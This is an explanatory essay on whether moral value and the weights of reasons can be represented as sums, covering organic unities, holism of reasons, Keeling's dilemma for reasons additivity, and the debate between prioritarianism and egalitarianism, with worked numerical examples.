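Adding up the values of states can count the same value more than once. Zimmerman imagines that John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting and smoking a cigar. This state is worth −10, but it includes two smaller states, his being pleased at her pain while sitting and his being pleased at her pain, which are also worth −10 each. These two parts sum to −20, although only one bad thing has happened. Zimmerman therefore adds only "basic" values, which are the values of states that have value but contain no smaller part that has any.

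### Why propositions seem to defeat addition

Graham Oddie found a more general version of this problem, and Brown gives it a simple form. Brown treats the bearers of value as propositions. One proposition is part of another if the second entails it, so a less specific proposition is a smaller part. For example, "she is happy" is part of "she is virtuous and happy", and "she is virtuous or happy" is part of "she is happy".

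What Brown calls Naive Additivity requires the value of "X and Y" always to be the value of X plus the value of Y. Now let Y be X itself. "X and X" is the same proposition as X, so

v(X) = v(X) + v(X),

and therefore v(X) = 0. As this holds for every proposition, nothing is better than anything else. Every moral view that makes any distinctions violates Naive Additivity, so the Kantian view does nothing unusual by violating it.

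The trouble is double counting. In the extreme case, the two parts are the same and we count everything twice. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" also overlap, because each entails "she is virtuous or happy". Brown therefore adds to X only what Y contributes beyond it:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y).

The last proposition, "not-X or Y", is the most we can learn from "X and Y" without repeating any of X. If we already know that she is virtuous, "she is vicious or happy" is just enough for us to infer that she is happy. With this correction, substituting X for Y implies only that the tautology "not-X or X" has zero value.

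### Solving for the values of the parts

Brown then shows that, once we avoid double counting, additivity does not limit how we value wholes. A whole here is a proposition that settles everything that matters. The Kantian example has four, with values of 6, 4, 2 and 0. The smallest parts, which Brown calls atoms, each rule out exactly one whole. Each whole in the example is therefore the conjunction of the three atoms that rule out the others. For instance, "She is virtuous and happy" is the conjunction of "She is not both virtuous and unhappy", "She is not both vicious and unhappy" and "She is not both vicious and happy".

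Let a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ be the values of the atoms that rule out the best, second-best, third-best and worst wholes. We need

- a₂ + a₃ + a₄ = 6
- a₁ + a₃ + a₄ = 4
- a₁ + a₂ + a₄ = 2
- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0.

Each atom appears in three of the equations. Adding all four gives three times the total of the atoms, and the right-hand sides come to 12, so the atoms total 4. Each equation leaves out one atom, so we find that atom's value by subtracting the equation's right-hand side from 4:

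| Atom | Value |
|---|---|
| She is not both virtuous and happy | −2 |
| She is not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
| She is not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| She is not both vicious and happy | 4 |

The whole "virtuous and happy" is then worth 0 + 2 + 4 = 6, and the whole "vicious and happy" is worth −2 + 0 + 2 = 0, as required.

The table also shows the double counting. "She is virtuous" rules out the two vicious wholes, so it is worth 2 + 4 = 6. "She is happy" rules out the two unhappy wholes, so it is worth 0 + 2 = 2. These values add up to 8, but the whole is worth only 6, because both propositions include the atom worth 2 and the sum counts it twice.

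With these values, happiness can also help in one case and hurt in the other. When a virtuous person becomes happy, the atom worth 0 replaces the one worth −2, a gain of 2. When a vicious person becomes happy, the atom worth 2 replaces the one worth 4, a loss of 2. These changes involve different atoms, even though we describe both as adding happiness.

The method works for any finite number n ≥ 2 of wholes. To find an atom's value, we add up the values of all the wholes, divide by n − 1, and subtract the value of the whole that the atom rules out. There is always exactly one solution, so we could reproduce any ranking of the wholes by adding up the values of atoms.

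A further assumption restricts the values a little. Some philosophers think that a proposition and its negation must have opposite values, so that if it is good that she is happy, it is equally bad that she is not. Together with additivity, this implies that the values of all the wholes add up to zero. The Kantian values add up to 12, but subtracting their mean from each gives −3, −1, 1 and 3, which add up to zero. This preserves the order and the relative sizes of the gaps, so Brown doubts that the restriction matters in practice.

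### Parts that can exist alone

Brown concludes that it doesn't matter whether value is additive over propositions. This conclusion depends on the result about wholes and on the premise that only the values of things that can exist on their own matter in practice. "Either you win the lottery or you are killed" cannot be true on its own, because one of the two things has to happen to make it true. Whether you want it to be true depends on which one happens, so you care about the more specific propositions. Similarly, to decide whether to help someone who may be virtuous or vicious, we need to know how bad each possible mistake would be, and we find that out by comparing wholes.

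Physical parts are different because their values can matter apart from the whole. We can cut a painting in half and hang the halves separately, and a painter who likes only one part of a picture has a reason to crop it. Suppose a painting is good because its halves contrast with each other. Neither half has this contrast by itself, so the value of the painting need not be the sum of their values. We cannot choose the values of the halves to make the sum come out right, because we can judge each half on its own. Brown thinks additivity is a substantive claim in such cases, and an implausible one. The same is true of the parts of a song, such as the verse or the vocal line, because they can also be performed alone.

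One objection to Brown's method is that the values of the parts should normally explain the value of the whole, but Brown works out the values of the atoms from the wholes and then adds them up again. It would be circular to say that virtuous happiness is worth 6 because its atoms are worth 0, 2 and 4. Brown replies that he is only discussing whether the totals match, since philosophers often claim that they cannot match on a view like Kant's. He agrees that an explanatory version of additivity would be significant, but he finds it very implausible for propositions, because atoms contain the least information of all. This reply answers the claim that the numbers cannot add up, but Moore can still say that the combination explains the value.

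Oddie's own solution stays closer to the ordinary idea of a part. He requires the parts to come from at least two factors that can vary independently, and he calls a view additive if a sum works for at least one such choice of factors. The Kantian view is additive in this sense, because a sum works for virtue and desert. But suppose virtuous happiness is better than the other three outcomes, which are equally good. Whichever two factors we use, changing one of them lowers the value if we start from the best outcome but makes no difference if the other factor has already changed, so no sum fits. Values of 1, 0, 0 and 0 still represent the ordering, and Brown's atoms, worth −⅔, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, still add up to them.

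Brown objects that Oddie's requirement is arbitrary. If there are exactly five wholes, no set of independent factors can produce them, because the number of combinations is the product of the number of levels in each factor, and 5 is prime. So no view about five wholes could count as additive, however simple it was. But the requirement does rule out parts we invent only to make the sum work.

### Looking for the missing value

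Schwarz defends additivity as a rule for thinking about value rather than a discovery about it. If our values don't add up, he suggests, we have not yet identified what we ultimately care about. For example, he likes cycling and listening to music but dislikes doing both at once, because he also cares about being able to focus on what he is doing. Oddie similarly proposed treating additivity as an ideal that guides the search for intrinsic values.

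Schwarz thinks that the underlying requirement is separability, and that if it fails, something is missing from the list of what matters. But separability implies additivity only under further assumptions. A commenter on his essay questions one of them, restricted solvability, which guarantees that exact trade-offs exist.

Suppose one component combines happiness and desert, and the happiness of deserving people always matters more. The component might contribute between 10 and 20 for deserving people, depending on how happy they are, and between 0 and 5 for undeserving people. If an exact exchange requires a contribution of 7, no level of happiness can supply it, because 7 falls in the gap between these two "islands" of possible values.

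The commenter suggests we might embed the outcomes in a larger set without gaps, find a sum there, and then apply it to the original outcomes. Schwarz agrees that this may work. But the ranking would have to extend to the added outcomes without losing separability, and we would need some reason to accept the extended ranking. The usual proof does not supply a sum when there is a gap, though one may still exist.

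The rule may also become too easy to follow. Schwarz allows that someone might care about being rich, being famous, and not being both. These three values cannot vary independently, because the first two determine the third. Only four of the eight combinations are possible, so the additive theorem does not apply, since it requires factors that can be combined freely. Schwarz also acknowledges that we can always treat the complete outcome as a single ultimate value. Finding a hidden value is therefore informative only if we have some reason to care about it besides making the sum work. Focus and desert are plausible candidates, since people care about both in many other situations.

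### Can an improvement in one respect make things worse?

Ruth Chang uses organic unities to argue against Strong Pareto, a principle much weaker than additivity. Under Strong Pareto, one thing is better overall than another if it is better in some dimension and at least as good in all the others. Chang objects that more pleasure might unbalance a life and make it worse. Her other examples include a murder-mystery epilogue that adds literary merit to *Pride and Prejudice* in one respect but spoils the novel.

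Hedden and Muñoz defend Strong Pareto in *Dimensions of Value*. Suppose one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning. If the second life is worse because it is unbalanced, they say, then balance is itself a dimension of value. They suggest measuring it as −2 times the difference between the other two scores. The lives then score (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100). The second is no longer at least as good in every dimension, so Strong Pareto doesn't imply that it is better. Adding the scores gives totals of 100 and 50, which makes the first life better, as Chang thinks.

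If balance is not a dimension, they imply that the second life is not worse, since it is much better in one way and no worse in any other. Balance can still matter indirectly. If we add the square roots of the scores for pleasure and meaning, a life with 49 of each gets 7 + 7 = 14, while one with 100 and 0 gets 10. But on this view, more pleasure always makes a life better if nothing else changes.

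They answer the objection that you can have "too much of a good thing" in a similar way. Boldness makes people better up to a point and then makes them reckless, so the relevant dimension is how close someone is to the right amount of boldness. They define a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, and that affects how good they are overall.

This definition does much of the work. If overall value must respond to every dimension, any apparent counterexample to Strong Pareto shows only that we have listed the wrong dimensions. Chang could reply that balance is a relation between goods and not a further good. It is hard to see how to settle that dispute by comparing lives, because both sides can accept the same ranking. Writing p for pleasure and m for meaning, the formula

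p + m − 2|p − m|

gives Chang's verdict about the two lives whether or not balance is a separate good. Raising pleasure from 50 to 100 lowers the value from 100 to 50 if meaning is 50, but raises it from 50 to 200 if meaning is 100. The ordering is not separable in pleasure and meaning, but the formula is a utility function for it.

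## If reasons change with context, can numbers still represent them?

Moore and Chang ask how good things are, but many disputes about addition in ethics concern what people ought to do. Philosophers often explain this in terms of reasons, which are considerations that count for or against an act. A promise to visit your mother is a reason to visit her, and tiredness is a reason to stay at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes morality as a function that takes such considerations and gives verdicts, such as "permissible" or "required".

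A reason for an act doesn't have to depend on how good the outcome would be. For example, many people think you should keep a promise even if breaking it would do slightly more good. We can still rank situations by how strong the overall reason for an act is in each, just as we can rank outcomes by how good they are. We can then ask again whether a utility function can represent the ranking and whether that function can be a sum.

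### What contrast arguments assume

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975 James Rachels used this method to argue that active euthanasia (killing a patient) is no worse in itself than passive euthanasia (letting the patient die). He compared a man who drowns his cousin with a man who sets out to drown his cousin, finds him already drowning, and does nothing. Neither man's conduct seems morally worse. Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in euthanasia either.

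Shelly Kagan criticised this kind of argument in *The additive fallacy* (1988). According to Brown, Kagan thinks it relies on the unstated assumption that value is additive. If killing always adds the same amount of wrongness, and it adds nothing in the drowning cases, then it adds nothing in any other case.

This inference fails under other rules. Suppose killing is 10 units more wrong than letting die when the agent means well, but both are 50 units wrong when the motive is murderous. Then the two drownings are equally wrong, as Rachels thinks, but killing a patient out of kindness is worse than letting the patient die. A rule that multiplies can have a similar effect. If killing is twice as wrong as letting die, it adds 30 units when letting die has a wrongness of 30, and nothing when letting die is not wrong.

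Rachels's inference requires only separability, which is weaker than full additivity. Separability implies that if killing and letting die are equally wrong against one background, they are equally wrong against every other. Both rules violate separability, although the doubling rule does so only because wrongness can be zero.

In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill discusses a rival pair of cases in which killing does seem worse than letting die. He argues that at least one of the two intuitions must be mistaken. That follows if each intuition is about killing and letting die in general. But if the intuitions are only about particular cases, both can be correct, because the difference between killing and letting die may matter in one context and not in the other.

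### How context changes a reason

Jonathan Dancy, who also thinks that the value of a part can vary with the whole it belongs to, is the best-known defender of the holism of reasons. On this view, a consideration can be a reason for an act in one context and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. Dancy and other holists distinguish several ways in which context affects a reason. The strengths in this table are only illustrative:

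| Effect | Reason | Feature of the context | Strength without the feature | Strength with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabler | You promised to do it | Someone forced you to promise | 5 | 0 |
| Enabler | It would benefit a creature | The creature is sentient | 0 | 5 |
| Intensifier | Someone needs your help | You are the only person around | 5 | 8 |
| Attenuator | Someone needs your help | Their trouble is their own fault | 5 | 3 |
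| Reversal | A thing looks red, so it may be red | You took a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red | 5 | −5 |

The last example comes from Dancy's entry *Moral Particularism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that reasons for action can reverse too. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if you want to protest against the law.

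Numbers can change with context, but in these cases they cannot be a sum of separate contributions from the reason and the feature of the context. Being the only person around strengthens the case for helping if someone needs help and makes no difference if nobody does. A sum would add the same amount for this feature in both cases. The same argument applies to the disabler, the enabler and the attenuator, since none of them matters unless the reason it affects is present. In the colour example, the drug weakens the case for "it is red" if the thing looks red and strengthens it if the thing looks blue.

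One reply to holism is to include the context in the reason. Perhaps your reason to keep a promise is that you made it freely. Dancy answers that the absence of force does not count in favour of keeping the promise, but only enables the promise to do so. On either account, the strength of the reason is 5P(1 − D), where P is 1 if you promised, D is 1 if someone forced you to, and each is otherwise 0. Both sides can therefore accept the same numbers, although they disagree about which fact is the reason.

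### No weights fit "exactly one"

Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, gives a formal model of the idea that we weigh reasons as if on a pair of scales. Each factor xᵢ is 1 if it obtains and −1 if it does not. Each has a weight wᵢ, which is positive if the factor counts in favour of the act and negative if it counts against. We ought to do the act if the total

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

is high enough, which in the basic model means above zero. For going to the dentist, having a toothache might have a weight of 3 and having to pay a weight of −1. With a toothache and a bill, the total is 3 − 1 = 2, so we ought to go. With neither, it is −3 + 1 = −2, so we ought not to.

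Keeling then imagines a bomb that would destroy all life on Earth. It has one switch in London and one in Chicago, and it detonates if the switches are in opposite positions. Both switches are now up. Two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip one switch at midnight, and guards protect both switches. We ought to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, but not if both or neither do.

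Suppose some weights w₁ and w₂ give the right verdicts, so that we ought to panic if the total is at least some threshold t. Then:

1. If both villains get through, we ought not to panic, so w₁ + w₂ < t.
2. If neither does, we ought not to panic, so −w₁ − w₂ < t.
3. If only the London villain does, we ought to panic, so w₁ − w₂ ≥ t.
4. If only the Chicago villain does, we ought to panic, so −w₁ + w₂ ≥ t.

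Adding the first two inequalities gives 0 < 2t, so t is positive. Adding the last two gives 0 ≥ 2t, so t is not positive. These contradict each other, so no such weights exist. Keeling's own proof sets the threshold at zero, but this version shows that no other threshold works either. He notes that the problem is well known in machine learning. If we draw the four situations as the corners of a square, the two in which we ought to panic are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

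Dancy's colour example has the same structure. If the thing must be either red or blue, we should believe that it is red if it looks red or we have taken the drug, but not both.

Defenders of addition can reply that Keeling misidentifies the reasons in the example. They can say that the reason to panic is that the bomb will detonate, and that a single weight for detonation gives the right verdict in all four situations. Or they can accept that each villain's success is a reason, but only a derivative one, which gets its force from the more basic fact that everyone will die, and claim that only ultimate reasons add up. Keeling grants that neither reply is obviously ad hoc. The first resembles adding desert to the Kantian example, where changing the factors also made a sum possible.

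### "Both" and "at least one"

Keeling's main argument concerns more ordinary cases. In a conjunctive case, we ought to do something only if two factors are both present. For example, you are meeting a secret agent in a pub, and you know only that she will wear a grey trenchcoat and a Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament badge. If a woman in the corner has just one of these, you don't have enough reason to believe she is the agent, but if she has both, you do. In a disjunctive case, either factor is enough. If you promised your grandmother that you would give to the homeless, and giving would also be kind, either fact is a sufficient reason to give.

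In Keeling's model, the totals when only one factor obtains are w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁. In a conjunctive case both must fail, and in a disjunctive case both must pass. But one is the negative of the other, so the only possibility is that both are zero. Everything then depends on what the model does with a tie:

| Factors that obtain | Total if both weights are 1 | Verdict if the total must exceed zero | Verdict if zero is enough |
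|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | Ought | Ought |
| Exactly one | 0 | Ought not | Ought |
| Neither | −2 | Ought not | Ought not |

The model can handle conjunctive cases or disjunctive ones, but not both. Keeling argues that denying either kind creates a problem. Without disjunctive cases, two sufficient reasons could never occur together, and it is hard to explain why unless one disables the other, which would violate separability. Without conjunctive cases, we would never need to add reasons up, because one sufficient reason would always settle the matter.

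Two changes to the model don't resolve the dilemma. If a missing factor counts as 0 instead of −1, the model can handle disjunctive cases but not conjunctive ones. If each weight can be anything from 0.5 to 1, the two kinds of case still need different rules. The total must be positive for every choice of weights in conjunctive cases, and for at least one choice in disjunctive cases.

An adjustable threshold solves the numerical problem. With weights of 1, a threshold of 1 gives the conjunctive verdicts and a threshold of −1 gives the disjunctive ones. Keeling objects that something must then explain which threshold applies. The weights cannot explain it, since they are the same in both cases. Appealing to the fact that the case is conjunctive would be circular, because the threshold was supposed to explain that fact. A priority ranking of the factors fails too, since the same two factors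 can occur in both kinds of case. For example, a witness might be asked whether she saw both defendants enter a bank, or whether she saw either of them.

Still, the threshold is often just the strength of an opposing reason. In an example from Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?*, a film and a restaurant are both reasons to cross a bridge, and a $25 toll is a reason not to. If the film has a strength of 20, the restaurant 15 and the toll 25, you should cross only if both the film and the restaurant are available. If the toll had a strength of 10, either would be enough. The strength of the toll therefore determines whether the case is conjunctive or disjunctive.

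Keeling excludes such examples by requiring all other considerations to be balanced, but it is doubtful that they are balanced in his own cases. Most women in pubs are not secret agents, so you have reason to doubt that a particular woman is one before you notice her coat. Even the bank example can be represented as a sum. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 if the witness saw the corresponding defendant and −1 if she did not, and let q be 1 if the question is about either defendant and −1 if it is about both. Then x₁ + x₂ + q is positive exactly when she should say yes. It is odd to call the wording of the question a reason to say yes, which is close to Keeling's complaint about extra terms, but the sum still gives the right answer.

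So the dilemma is a problem for a particular model of weighing, while the bomb example rules out every sum over its two factors. There are 16 ways to assign "ought" and "ought not" to the four combinations of two yes-or-no factors. A weighted sum with a freely chosen threshold can reproduce 14 of them. The two exceptions are "ought" when exactly one factor is present and "ought" when both or neither are.

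### When two reasons are weaker than one

John Horty describes a case of the second kind. You are thinking about going for a run. Heat is a reason not to run, and so is rain, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat more bearable. So you might have enough reason to run if it is both hot and rainy, or neither, but not if it is only one. In *"Adding Up" Reasons*, Nair (2021) collects several such examples, including one of a jogger who finds the combination so pleasant that it is a reason to run.

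Reasons for belief can behave in the same way. In Nair's example, John and Bill dislike each other and are rarely at the same party. Learning that John will attend is a reason to believe that exactly one of them will, and so is learning that Bill will attend, but learning that both will attend rules this out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that only John comes, a 10% chance that only Bill comes, and a 1% chance that both do. The chance that exactly one comes is then 20%. It rises to 10/11, or about 91%, if we learn only that John is coming or only that Bill is, and falls to zero if we learn that both are.

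Nair's earlier paper suggests that only non-derivative reasons add up. Heat and rain matter because they make running unpleasant, so we should count the unpleasantness once instead of adding the heat to the rain. But Nair points out that the film and the restaurant are also derivative reasons to cross the bridge, because crossing is only a means to enjoying them. If derivative reasons don't add up, addition no longer explains the example that made it attractive.

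A more recent proposal, in Chris Tucker's *The Weight of Reasons* (2025), handles this better. Tucker thinks we should add fundamental reasons that do not overlap, for fully specific options, while holding the context fixed. We can then compare whole plans for the evening. Crossing the bridge for both the film and dinner is worth 20 + 15 − 25 = 10, crossing for the film alone is worth −5, and staying at home is worth 0. If the film and dinner are at the same time, the best plan that involves crossing is worth −5, so you should stay at home. Nair had used this scheduling conflict as a counterexample to simple addition.

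Restricting the reasons to ones that do not overlap prevents double counting. For example, the fact that an act would cause pain and the fact that it would cause severe pain are both reasons against it, but the second already includes the first.

In *A Holist Balance Scale* (2022), Tucker also uses holism to defend addition. Suppose the reason to benefit Bert has a strength of 10 when only he can benefit, and the same is true of Ernie, but the total is 18 when both can benefit. Tucker suggests that each benefit attenuates the other, so the sum is 9 + 9. The strengths still add up within each context, but a factor no longer contributes the same fixed amount in every context. An opposing reason with a strength of 19 would therefore outweigh the combined reasons, although it would not if they added up to 10 + 10.

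If we could adjust the terms freely, we could write any total as a sum. Tucker's view limits these adjustments by giving each reason a default weight and requiring a disabler, an attenuator or something similar to explain every departure from that weight.

### A number for every combination

We can represent all of these cases by giving a number to each full combination of factors. For verdicts, 1 means "ought" and 0 means "ought not". The other numbers are strengths, and those for running are invented:

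| Case | Neither factor | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panic (London villain, Chicago villain) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Believe she is the agent (coat, badge) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Give money (promise, kindness) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reason not to run (heat, rain) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| The same, for the jogger who likes both | 0 | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| Reason to help (Bert, Ernie) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 18 |

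Each row is a utility function for the ranking of its four combinations, and a longer table would work for any finite number of factors. *The Composition of Reasons* (2013) defends a similar view, that several reasons make up a further, complex reason, and that their combined weight is just the weight of that complex reason.

Some verdicts may need more than one number per reason. It seems permissible to stand by when saving a child would leave you severely burned, although saving the child is better. Josh Gert and others therefore distinguish a reason's power to justify an act from its power to require one. In the encyclopedia's illustration, avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 but a requiring weight of only 5, while saving the child has 100 of each. An option is permissible if no alternative's requiring weight exceeds its own justifying weight. Standing by is therefore permissible,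 since 500 is more than 100, and so is saving the child, since 100 is more than 5. On one version of the view, requiring weight also settles which option is better, so saving the child is better because 100 is more than 5. If each reason had only one weight, standing by could not be both worse and permissible under the usual rule that we may never choose the option with weaker reasons.

### A function that nobody can write down

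Dancy draws a more radical conclusion from holism. He defends a form of moral particularism which holds that moral thought does not depend on principles, and that context affects reasons in too many ways for any finite set of principles to capture. If he is right, nobody can write down a general formula for what we ought to do, but a function might still exist.

Most philosophers on both sides of this debate accept supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral respect. If supervenience is true, each complete non-moral description of a situation has only one correct verdict, so there is a function from descriptions to verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that both sides generally refuse to count such functions as moral principles, because they are enormously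 long, include irrelevant details and explain nothing. A particularist can therefore accept that this function exists and still deny that there are moral principles.

A function can exist even if no finite rule describes it. Suppose there is an infinite list of situations, each with a verdict of right or wrong. We can list all the rules that can be stated in a finite text and give a verdict in every situation. Now take a morality whose verdict in the first situation is the opposite of the first rule's, whose verdict in the second is the opposite of the second rule's, and so on. It differs from every rule on the list in at least one situation, so no finite rule captures it. But it has exactly one verdict for each situation, so we can represent it with a function that assigns 1 to "right" and 0 to "wrong".

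The same is true of the strengths of reasons. A utility function can represent any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set, so it can represent such a ranking of the listed situations even if the ranking follows no pattern.

Holism alone does not rule out short rules, such as "panic if exactly one villain gets through" or "pleasure is good unless it is malicious". The encyclopedia notes that Kant can be read as a holist with a principle, since he seems to think that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only if it is consistent with the moral law. Dancy replies that if reasons are holistic, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". His opponents answer that whether they would be accidents depends on what goodness is, not on whether reasons vary with context. *Weighing Reasons* also expresses doubt that the case for holism leads to particularism.

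Selim Berker raises a different objection in *Particular Reasons*. He argues that particularists must deny that anyone could express the "combinatorial function", which takes reasons to verdicts, in finite terms. He thinks this leaves them without a coherent idea of what it is for a reason to count in favour of an act. Lechler, in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that they can legitimately speak of reasons without knowing that each one always pushes the overall verdict in its own direction. Berker's objection concerns the meaning of "reason", so even if he is right, the verdicts could still form a function.

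To show that no function exists, a particularist needs a further premise. One option is to deny supervenience, which means allowing that two situations with the same non-moral description could differ in what we ought to do. No function from those descriptions would then give the right verdict in both, but we could still assign numbers to the situations themselves, as long as each has one verdict. *Particularism and Supervenience* discusses an argument of Dancy's against supervenience, and defends a modified version of supervenience that, according to the paper, implies that there are some true moral principles.

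Denying that all strengths are comparable would be more effective. As Nair points out, giving every reason a number makes any two reasons comparable. If there are two reasons such that neither is stronger and they are not equally strong, the ranking of strengths is incomplete, and no utility function can represent it. But this premise is independent of particularism. Someone who thinks morality consists of two short, exceptionless principles could also hold that there is no fact about which matters more when they conflict.

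## How do desert and equality enter a utility function?

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of people's welfare, regardless of who gets it. A tiny gain in the total can justify taking from people who have almost nothing and giving to people who have plenty. Feldman (2012), in *Adjusting utility for justice*, calls this "objection from justice" the most profound moral objection to act utilitarianism.

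Philosophers have proposed different formulas for giving priority to people who are worse off, for valuing equality, and for valuing people's getting what they deserve. These formulas differ in whether they are separable across people. A formula is separable if its ranking of changes to some people's welfare never depends on the welfare of the people those changes don't affect.

### Priority to the worse off

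Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* starts from an example of Thomas Nagel's. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. Parfit puts the children's welfare at 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, but Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child.

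On what Parfit calls the Priority View, benefits matter more the worse off the people who receive them are. The usual formula is

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where w₁ to wₙ are people's levels of welfare and g is an increasing, concave function, so each further unit of welfare adds less value than the one before. The view does not settle how quickly the value of a unit falls, and different choices of g can give different verdicts. The table compares four functions in Nagel's example and in another of Parfit's, where half the world is at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 145.

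| Value of welfare w | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Unequal world (100, 200) | Equal world (145, 145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w (utilitarianism) | 30 | **34** | **300** | 290 |
| √w | 7.63 | **8.00** | **24.14** | 24.08 |
| log w | 5.30 | **5.42** | 9.90 | **9.95** |
| −1/w | **−0.150** | −0.151 | −0.0150 | **−0.0138** |

The logarithmic function ranks the equal world higher but still ranks the suburb above the city. Only the last function, which gives the most priority to the worse off, ranks the city higher, as Nagel does. None of the four gives the worse off absolute priority. In the first three rows, a large enough benefit to the healthy child could outweigh a small one to the second child. In the last row, raising the healthy child's welfare above its level in the city can add at most 0.05 to the total, so some losses to the second child are too large for any gain to the healthy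 child to offset.

The formula has one term per person, so it is separable across people. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high up a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. Likewise, a badly off person's claim to help depends on how low their welfare is, not on whether anyone else has more.

In the Priority View, Parfit stipulates that every unit of welfare is an equal benefit, whoever receives it. Raising someone's welfare from 99 to 100 therefore benefits them as much as raising it from 9 to 10, but matters less morally. Economists often make a different claim, that an extra pound benefits a rich person less than a poor one.

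This requires a scale of welfare that we can fix without deciding how much each benefit matters. If someone relabelled √w as "welfare", the second row of the table would become utilitarianism, though the ranking would stay the same. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, doubts that prioritarianism is intelligible. Prioritarians need an independent way to tell that two benefits are the same size, such as comparing how long a pain lasts.

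### Equality and rank

Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Equality versus Priority*, adds that this is bad "when and because it is unfair". Most egalitarians also think it is better if people have more welfare.

One way to combine the two is to line people up from worst off to best off and give the worse off larger weights. With three people, we might multiply the lowest welfare by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, then add the results. Now compare two outcomes for the first two people, 8 and 8 or 4 and 15, while the third person's welfare stays fixed:

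| Third person | Others at 8 and 8 | Others at 4 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3×0 + 2×8 + 1×8 = **24** | 3×0 + 2×4 + 1×15 = 23 |
| 20 | 3×8 + 2×8 + 1×20 = 60 | 3×4 + 2×15 + 1×20 = **62** |

If the third person is at 0, it is better for the other two to have 8 each than 4 and 15, but if the third person is at 20, the reverse is true. So the ordering is not separable across people, and no sum of one term per person can represent it. But a single formula gives the values of all four distributions, and that formula is a utility function for the ordering.

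The reversal happens because the third person's position changes the weights of the other two. When those two move from 8 and 8 to 4 and 15, one loses 4 units and the other gains 7. If the third person is worst off, the loser's weight is 2 and the gainer's is 1, so the change subtracts 8 and adds 7. If the third person is best off, the weights are 3 and 2, so the change subtracts 12 and adds 14. The ranking reverses when the third person's welfare passes 13.

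The same numbers come from another formula, which shows where equality enters. For three people, the weighted sum always equals

2 × (total welfare) − ½ × (sum of the gaps between every pair of people).

With welfare levels of 4, 15 and 20, the total is 39 and the gaps are 11, 16 and 5, so the formula gives 78 − 16 = 62. The gaps are interaction terms, since each depends on two people's welfare. Economists use a similar formula with weights of 5, 3 and 1, which equals nine times average welfare multiplied by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, the best-known measure of inequality.

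In a large population, weights by rank can, oddly, give hardly any priority to the worse off of the two people we want to help. If 100 people are better off than both, and the weights continue in the same way, the two have weights of 102 and 101. With nobody above them, the weights would be 2 and 1.

The idea of equality does not determine a formula either. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, asks whether (10, 10, 10, 1) or (10, 1, 1, 1) is more unequal. In the first, one person bears the whole burden of the inequality, while equalizing the second would require moving a larger share of the welfare. The gaps between pairs add up to 27 in both cases, so the formula with gaps rates them equally unequal. The Gini coefficient, which also divides by the average, is 0.22 for the first and 0.52 for the second.

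### One ranking, two reasons

Broome distinguishes prioritarianism from egalitarianism by the form of their value functions, saying that only prioritarianism's is additively separable. He also describes a pair of alternatives involving risk that prioritarians must consider equally good, while egalitarians must rank one above the other.

In *Equality versus Priority*, from the same symposium, Fleurbaey (2015) replies that we should distinguish people's reasons for a ranking from the ranking itself. He argues that someone can favour both equality and separability, so some egalitarians and prioritarians may rank all outcomes the same way.

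The logarithmic version of the Priority View shows how this could happen. For a fixed number of people, adding the logarithms of their welfare levels ranks outcomes in the same order as the geometric mean of those levels. For levels of 100 and 200, the geometric mean is about 141 and the ordinary average is 150. The economist Anthony Atkinson measured inequality by the proportion by which such a mean falls short of the average, here about 6%. An egalitarian could therefore rank outcomes by average welfare multiplied by 1 minus Atkinson's measure, and agree with the prioritarian in every case. We cannot tell from the ranking whether inequality has reduced the value from 150 to 141, as the egalitarian would say, or the units above 100 matter less, as the prioritarian would say.

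So a non-separable ranking rules out the Priority View, but a separable one does not rule out a concern for equality.

### Must the ranking be separable across people?

The third person in the worked example could be an Inca peasant who died centuries ago. On the rank-weighted view, we would then have to know how well the peasant's life went before deciding whether two people alive today should get 8 each or 4 and 15, which many people find absurd.

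Parfit points out that an egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself will naturally apply the view to everyone who ever lives, including Inca peasants and Stone Age hunter-gatherers. To test this view, he supposes that the two halves of his unequal world have never heard of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. The inequality can't cause envy or give one half power over the other, so anyone who thinks it makes the world worse must think it is bad in itself. A prioritarian can prefer the equal world without comparing the two halves.

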